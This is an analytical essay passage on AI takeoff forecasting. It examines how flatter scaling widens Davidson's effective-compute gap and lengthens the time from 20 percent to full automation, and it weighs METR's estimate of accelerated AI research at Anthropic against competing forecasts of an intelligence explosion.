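Surveys of AI use and company profits measure something different from Davidson's threshold. Most companies haven't made the year-long effort to adapt that his definition allows for, and those that did may have designed their systems around models that are now a year old. A new model can raise the share of tasks AI could readily perform as soon as it comes out, but survey results change only after companies have bought it, tested it and reorganised.

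Asking whether a company uses AI doesn't measure a share of tasks either. A firm where one employee drafts emails with AI and a firm that has automated half its work both answer yes, so the results can overstate or understate that share.

Profits are a worse guide, because competition can pass the savings on to customers. Suppose a translation agency charges $110 for a document that costs it $100 to produce. AI cuts the cost to $40, but every other agency has the same AI, so the price falls to $44. The agency's profit drops from $10 to $4 per document, even though AI has taken over most of the work.

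### If AI has already passed 20 percent

Later flattening raises only the thresholds AI hasn't yet reached, so the more work AI can already do, the less the flattening widens Davidson's gap. The table uses his original curve, with a gap of 4 OOMs, and assumes that the slope halves from now on.

| Share of tasks AI can do when scaling flattens | OOMs already crossed | OOMs left at the old slope | OOMs left at half the slope | Whole gap |
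|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 30 percent | 0.6 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 40 percent | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 percent | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 |

If AI can still do only 10 percent of tasks, flattening also delays the start of takeoff. On Davidson's curve, going from 10 to 20 percent takes about 0.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, which flattening would double to 1.7. The gap from 20 percent to full automation would be another 8 OOMs.

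Passing 20 percent would also replace one of Davidson's guesses with an observation. If a model with 5 × 10^30 FLOP of effective compute can already do 20 percent of cognitive work, the 20 percent threshold is 1.3 OOMs below where he put it. With full automation still at 10^36 FLOP, the gap is then 5.3 OOMs, even if scaling does not get flatter. Keeping the gap at 4 OOMs would require lowering the full-automation threshold to 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

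## How long a wider gap takes to cross

Crossing a gap of 8 OOMs could take more or less than twice as long as crossing one of 4, because the speed changes along the way. Developers slow down when they eventually run out of spare chips to move into their largest training run, but they speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

### Human investment alone

Davidson first estimates the crossing time as if nobody used AI for research. After investors wake up to AI's value, four things make the largest run grow:

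| Factor | Growth after wake-up | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing in the largest run | Doubles every year | 0.31 |
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Operations per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10 |
| Software | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |

These add up to 0.65 OOMs a year, close to Davidson's figure of 0.7. He says the share triples each year, but the 72 percent growth rate he gives, compounded continuously, only doubles it. His total of 0.7 is consistent with doubling.

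But a run's share of the world's AI chips can't keep growing. If it is already 10 percent, it can grow at most tenfold. Davidson thought in 2023 that the share could grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, but that by 2030 it would have only 1 to 2 OOMs left to grow. Once the share reaches its limit, the crossing speed falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year.

If the share supplies 1 OOM, the other factors have to supply the rest:

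crossing time = (gap − 1) ÷ 0.4

By this calculation, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8. Crossing 2 OOMs takes 2.5 years, or 2.9 years at a constant 0.7 OOMs a year. Davidson gives 2 to 3 years for that gap.

The first OOM comes quickly because the chips already exist, and a company only has to take them off other work. After that, growth depends on new factories, better chips and better algorithms. An OOM takes about 1.4 years while the share is rising and 2.5 years afterwards. Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 OOMs therefore more than doubles the crossing time, from 7.5 to 17.5 years.

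### Faster growth since 2023

The 2025 recalibration of Davidson's model used much higher growth rates. Each year, training compute was growing 4- to 5-fold and algorithms were becoming 3 times as efficient, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold, or 1.08 orders of magnitude.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training compute grows only as fast as chip sales and software still triples every year, the crossing speed is 0.88 OOMs a year.

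| Gap | Human investment, 2023 estimate | 12-fold growth a year | Training compute limited by chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 2 to 3 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 4 OOMs | 7.5 years | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 OOMs | 12.5 years | 5.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 8 OOMs | 17.5 years | 7.4 years | 9.1 years |

Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, that share would have to rise by 0.2 to 0.3 OOMs a year, which uses up 1 OOM of room for the share to grow in three to five years. That is about long enough to cross a gap of 4 OOMs, but not one of 8.

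The largest training runs may no longer be growing that fast. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that physical training compute has grown little since the beginning of 2025. If other developers are in the same position, the largest run now uses a smaller share of the world's chips than it did then. A developer could still make a large jump in training compute later by using a larger share of existing chips.

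### What automation adds

None of these times allows for AI speeding up research. In Davidson's model, the boost depends on the share of research tasks that AI has automated, x:

smallest boost = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest boost = 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The smallest boost follows the same formula as Davidson's calculation for economic output. The largest applies if AI labour is so cheap that far more work goes into the automated tasks than before. The boost is about 1.2 to 2 times when AI has automated 20 percent of the tasks, 2 to 8 times at 50 percent, and 4 to 64 times at 75 percent.

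The exponent of 3 is Davidson's best guess at how much the remaining human tasks hold back overall progress. Research also needs resources such as laboratory equipment and chips for experiments, which neither people nor AI can replace with more thinking. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would make hardware research about 100 times faster.

The speedup from extra research also fades. In the model, each doubling of the total research done so far gives about 1.25 doublings of software. If that total is growing by 25 percent a year when AI suddenly doubles yearly research, it grows by 50 percent a year at first. If yearly research then goes on growing at its old rate, the total's growth falls to 36 percent after two years and 31 percent after four. Eventually the total is twice what it would have been, which adds 0.38 OOMs of software. Progress stays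 fast only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

Flatter scaling can weaken the feedback. If each order of magnitude of compute automates fewer tasks, the boost from the most recently automated tasks wears off before the next ones are automated.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the gap without automation takes about 12 years in the full model, longer than in the simple estimate because the full model includes more obstacles. With automation it takes about 5 years, making takeoff roughly 2.5 times faster. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In the median results, software's doubling time is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years when it is one year away.

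### When doubling the gap doesn't double the time

A simple calculation also gives a factor of 2.5. Suppose automation multiplies the crossing speed by 1 ÷ (1 − x), the smallest boost. Each part of the gap then takes 1 − x times as long as it would without AI. If x rises evenly from 0.2 to 1 across the gap, that multiplier averages 0.4. A gap of 4 OOMs would take 8 years to cross at 0.5 OOMs a year without AI, and 3.2 years with automation.

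A gap of 8 OOMs takes 6.4 years on the same assumptions, so a slope that is half as steep throughout still doubles the time. The result is different if scaling flattens only part of the way:

- If the slope halves between 20 and 50 percent of tasks, the gap grows by 1.5 OOMs and takeoff by almost 2 years.
- If it halves between 50 and 100 percent, the gap grows by 2.5 OOMs but takeoff by only 1.3 years.

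The late flattening adds more OOMs and less time, because AI is already doing much of the research when developers reach it.

A longer crossing also gives other inputs more time to grow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff during which a lab's computing power doubles every six months. If every gain in capability took twice as much research as expected, takeoff would last 36 months at the same research speed. But the lab has more chips during the extra months, so if quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, takeoff would last about 27 months. It would last about 29 if the lab's chips grew only 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold.

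Finally, a wider gap can mean more AI workers at each stage. When AI can do half of all tasks, a developer is 1.5 OOMs past the 20 percent threshold if the gap is 4 OOMs and 3 OOMs past it if the gap is 8. Much of the difference comes from cheaper chips and better software, which also make AI cheaper to run. If the additional workers square the boost, crossing 8 OOMs takes 3.4 years, hardly longer than crossing 4 OOMs with the original boost.

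The delay returns when bottlenecks limit how much automation can speed up the crossing. The table applies such limits, starting from 0.5 OOMs a year and using the smallest boost. The last column uses the long-tailed curve on which each OOM adds 25 percent less than the one before. It stops at 99 percent of tasks, about 15 OOMs above the 20 percent threshold.

| Largest possible speed-up | 4 OOMs | 8 OOMs | Long tail, to 99 percent |
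|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 16 years | 30 years |
| 2 times | 4.4 years | 8.9 years | 16 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 6.5 years | 6.5 years |
| No limit | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | 5.5 years |

Without a limit on how fast automated research can go, even the long tail takes less than six years, because progress gets faster as the remaining tasks get harder. With a limit of 2 times, it takes 16 years. A forecaster who expects a long tail therefore needs to know that limit at least as much as how many OOMs remain.

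The supply of chips for experiments is the most likely limit on how fast developers can cross the gap. AI can write code for a thousand experiments in a day, but a company with enough chips for fifty still has to choose which fifty to run. This limit matters more when the gap is wide, because developers would otherwise cross many orders of magnitude at high speed.

### The range of simulated takeoffs

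Davidson's 10,000 simulations vary the gap, investment growth and the strength of the feedback together. The table shows the number of years between automating 20 percent of tasks and automating 100 percent.

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in software and hardware research | All cognitive tasks, with a median full-automation threshold of about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
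| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 |

Takeoff lasts longer in research because it starts earlier there. When AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy, it may already be able to do 40 percent of research tasks. This head start is also one reason the whole-economy takeoff is so short.

The percentiles leave out every simulation in which full automation comes after 2100, which is more than a tenth of the total. Some of these would have had the slowest takeoffs. A forecaster who expects flatter scaling should give these cases more weight, so their 90th percentile should be higher than 12.5 years.

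Davidson also changed one input at a time, from its slow value to its fast one, to see which mattered most for takeoff speed. His ranking is:

1. The full-automation threshold
2. The effective-compute gap
3. How much research speeds up when twice as many people work on it
4. How much software improves with more research
5. How much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold back research
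7. How far longer thinking can replace training compute

Flatter scaling directly affects the first two. The threshold ranks above the gap partly because an easy threshold leaves no room for a wide gap and lets developers cross the gap while their largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Four of the other five concern the feedback from automation to research. In 2023 there was almost no direct evidence about how strong that feedback would be.

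### AI research at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

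The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because AECI understated Anthropic's earlier progress or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

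AECI measures capability gained per year, which is the slope multiplied by the crossing speed, so it can inform estimates of takeoff time without separate estimates of either. Suppose 4 OOMs would have taken 3.7 years at the old pace. At twice that pace they would take 1.9 years, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives 2.9 to 1.2 years. If scaling had already become flatter by 2026, the doubled pace already includes the effect, and only further flattening would add time. If the slope halved from now on and nothing else changed, takeoff would again take 3.7 years.

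METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public scores alone are weaker evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) grants that released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at the model Mythos, followed by progress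 at the old rate, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

A one-time change could still explain a lasting increase in pace, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If reinforcement learning is the cause, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice the old one, but if AI's help with research is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. Another year of scores would help to tell the two explanations apart.

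### How much faster the researchers are

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. Effective compute grows through better software and more training compute. If each supplied half of past growth and training compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
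2. Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of chips stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra puts it at about 10 times today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold boost, which is close. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

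If the same calculation leaves out the third step, doubling the overall pace of progress takes 9 times as much labour, quadrupling it takes 49 times as much, and increasing it eightfold takes 225 times as much. AI might well supply that much labour, since companies can run many copies. But if it can't, progress levels off at a few times the old pace, and a wider gap again takes almost proportionally longer to cross.

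More chips would relax the requirement. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by that share would give AI 44 percent of the acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because chips used for experiments are counted separately.

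The difference is important for a wide gap because AI labour can multiply quickly as software improves, but the number of chips can't grow as fast. If half of the acceleration came from moving chips into research, Anthropic has used up part of a one-time gain, much like the first OOM of the crossing. After that, its research compute can grow only as fast as it can buy chips or take them from customers.

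### Forecasts with other starting and finishing points

METR's findings led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with the most aggressive author's settings. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

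They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

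The first three methods assume no further acceleration from automation, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on compounding, but they rely heavily on data from one company. When Lifland and colleagues also require the full model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, its forecast date moves later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warns that small changes in an exponential trend can shift the date a lot.

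A forecast for AI research is best compared with Davidson's results for research tasks. If AI became able to do 20 percent of AI research tasks at the beginning of 2026 and can do all of them by the end of 2027, the crossing takes two years. That would be a fast takeoff but well within the range Davidson expected: in his simulations, the 10th percentile is 1.6 years and the 20th is 2.2. His figures also include research on chips, which a superhuman AI researcher might not be able to take over immediately.

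The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from a different starting point. Gan explains that its takeoff period runs from an automated coder, which fully automates software engineering, to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Project estimates that this would take 1.5 years at full speed. Davidson's median is about three years, twice as long, but much of that period may have passed by the time an automated coder exists.

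In the simple calculation for a gap of 4 OOMs, going from 50 to 100 percent of all cognitive tasks takes 1.25 of the 3.2 years. If the automated coder can do 50 percent of tasks and the same proportion holds, 1.5 years from the automated coder corresponds to about 3.8 years from the 20 percent threshold, which is slower than Davidson's median. If the coder can do only 30 percent, the same 1.5 years corresponds to about two years. A reader therefore has to know what share of tasks the automated coder can do before comparing the two timelines. The same caution applies to Bodkin's forecast for AI research.

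### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop between better AI and better AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion.

One way to picture the claim is to give a loop that just sustains itself a strength of 1. Naam's estimate is then 0.1 to 0.2. If people improve AI by 1 OOM, the better AI adds another 0.2 OOMs at most, that adds 0.04, and so on:

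total gain = 1 ÷ (1 − strength)

At 0.2, the total is 1.25 OOMs, and at 0.1 it is 1.11. People would still have to supply at least 3.2 of the 4 OOMs in Davidson's gap. Takeoff would be at most 1.25 times as fast as without automation, compared with 2.5 times in Davidson's model. At 0.2, automation would shorten the 12-year crossing only to about 10 years, and doubling the gap would roughly double the time.

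Naam argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that impressive gains in AI's output have led to much smaller gains in results. He also argued that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration.

He published this in September 2026, six weeks before METR's assessment, which considerably weakens that last point. It weakens the others much less. A tenfold boost to labour that only doubles progress is a sign of strong diminishing returns. And a loop can speed up progress for a year or two without being strong enough to keep it accelerating.

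Still, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate. At that strength, the loop raises progress by at most a quarter, whereas Lifland and colleagues infer a 70 percent boost from METR's figures. Tadepalli's earlier estimates also put AI's capability and efficiency above the rate needed for software progress to keep accelerating, although efficiency was only just above it. But Naam could be right if most of Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning or extra research compute. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

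### Could takeoff last for decades?

Davidson argues that three claims are hard to reconcile: full automation doesn't take an extremely large amount of compute, AI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year before it reaches full automation, and decades will pass between that point and full automation. If AI becomes that valuable, investment surges and AI speeds up research, so the largest training run grows fast enough to reach any moderate compute requirement for full automation within about ten years.

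Flatter scaling doesn't contradict this argument, because it raises the full-automation threshold and so denies the second claim. The question is how high the threshold would have to be. With the 20 percent threshold at 10^32 FLOP and Davidson's slow growth rates of 2023, the results are:

| Slope from the 20 percent threshold on | Full-automation threshold | Time without automation | Time if automation speeds it up 2.5 times |
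|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 10^36 FLOP | 7.5 years | 3 years |
| Half | 10^40 FLOP | 17.5 years | 7 years |
| A quarter | 10^48 FLOP | 37.5 years | 15 years |

If the slope were halved, takeoff would still fit within Davidson's ten years. A 20-year takeoff with help from AI would require a gap of 21 OOMs and a threshold of 10^53 FLOP, a trillion times Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. If automation didn't help, a gap of 9 OOMs and a threshold of 10^41 FLOP, equal to Cotra's estimate, would be enough. Both thresholds would have to be higher at the faster growth rates measured since 2023. Flatter scaling is therefore unlikely to stretch takeoff over decades unless growth in compute also slows.

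Some historical evidence supports a slow crossing. Davidson notes that AI took decades to get from beginner level to beating the best players at chess, checkers and Go. But far less money went into those programs, and they didn't help to design their successors. They also spent many of those years surpassing amateurs, who weren't paid to play.

Investors could slow the crossing if they reacted to weaker returns. Davidson's model doesn't allow for this, since it raises investment at fixed rates after wake-up. Suppose one more OOM of training automates another 20 percentage points of tasks, worth $10 trillion a year, and the developer collects 1 percent of that, or $100 billion. At half the slope, the same OOM adds 10 points and the developer collects $50 billion.

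| Cost of the training run | Time to earn it back at the old slope | At half the slope |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| $100 billion | 1 year | 2 years |
| $1 trillion | 10 years | 20 years |

Whether or not scaling is flatter, the cheapest run is a good investment and the most expensive one is a bad investment, at least if a better model will replace it within a few years. Flatter scaling determines whether the run in between is a good investment. Investors might accept a year's wait but not two, especially if competitors keep pushing down the price. Governments might pay for larger runs for military reasons, even if the developer couldn't earn the money back.

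So far, revenue is growing fast enough to encourage more spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's own growth rate increases.

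If investors pulled back, the effects of the wider gap and slower growth on the crossing time would multiply. Suppose the gap doubles to 8 OOMs while progress across it without AI's help slows from 0.88 to 0.5 OOMs a year. The crossing would then take 16 years instead of 4.6. Automation would shorten that, but perhaps by a factor of less than 2.5, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

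Investors are most likely to lose patience while AI still earns little, before it reaches the 20 percent threshold. A collapse in spending at that stage would delay takeoff rather than lengthen it. Once AI can add $10 trillion a year to the economy, even a small part of that can pay for very large training runs.
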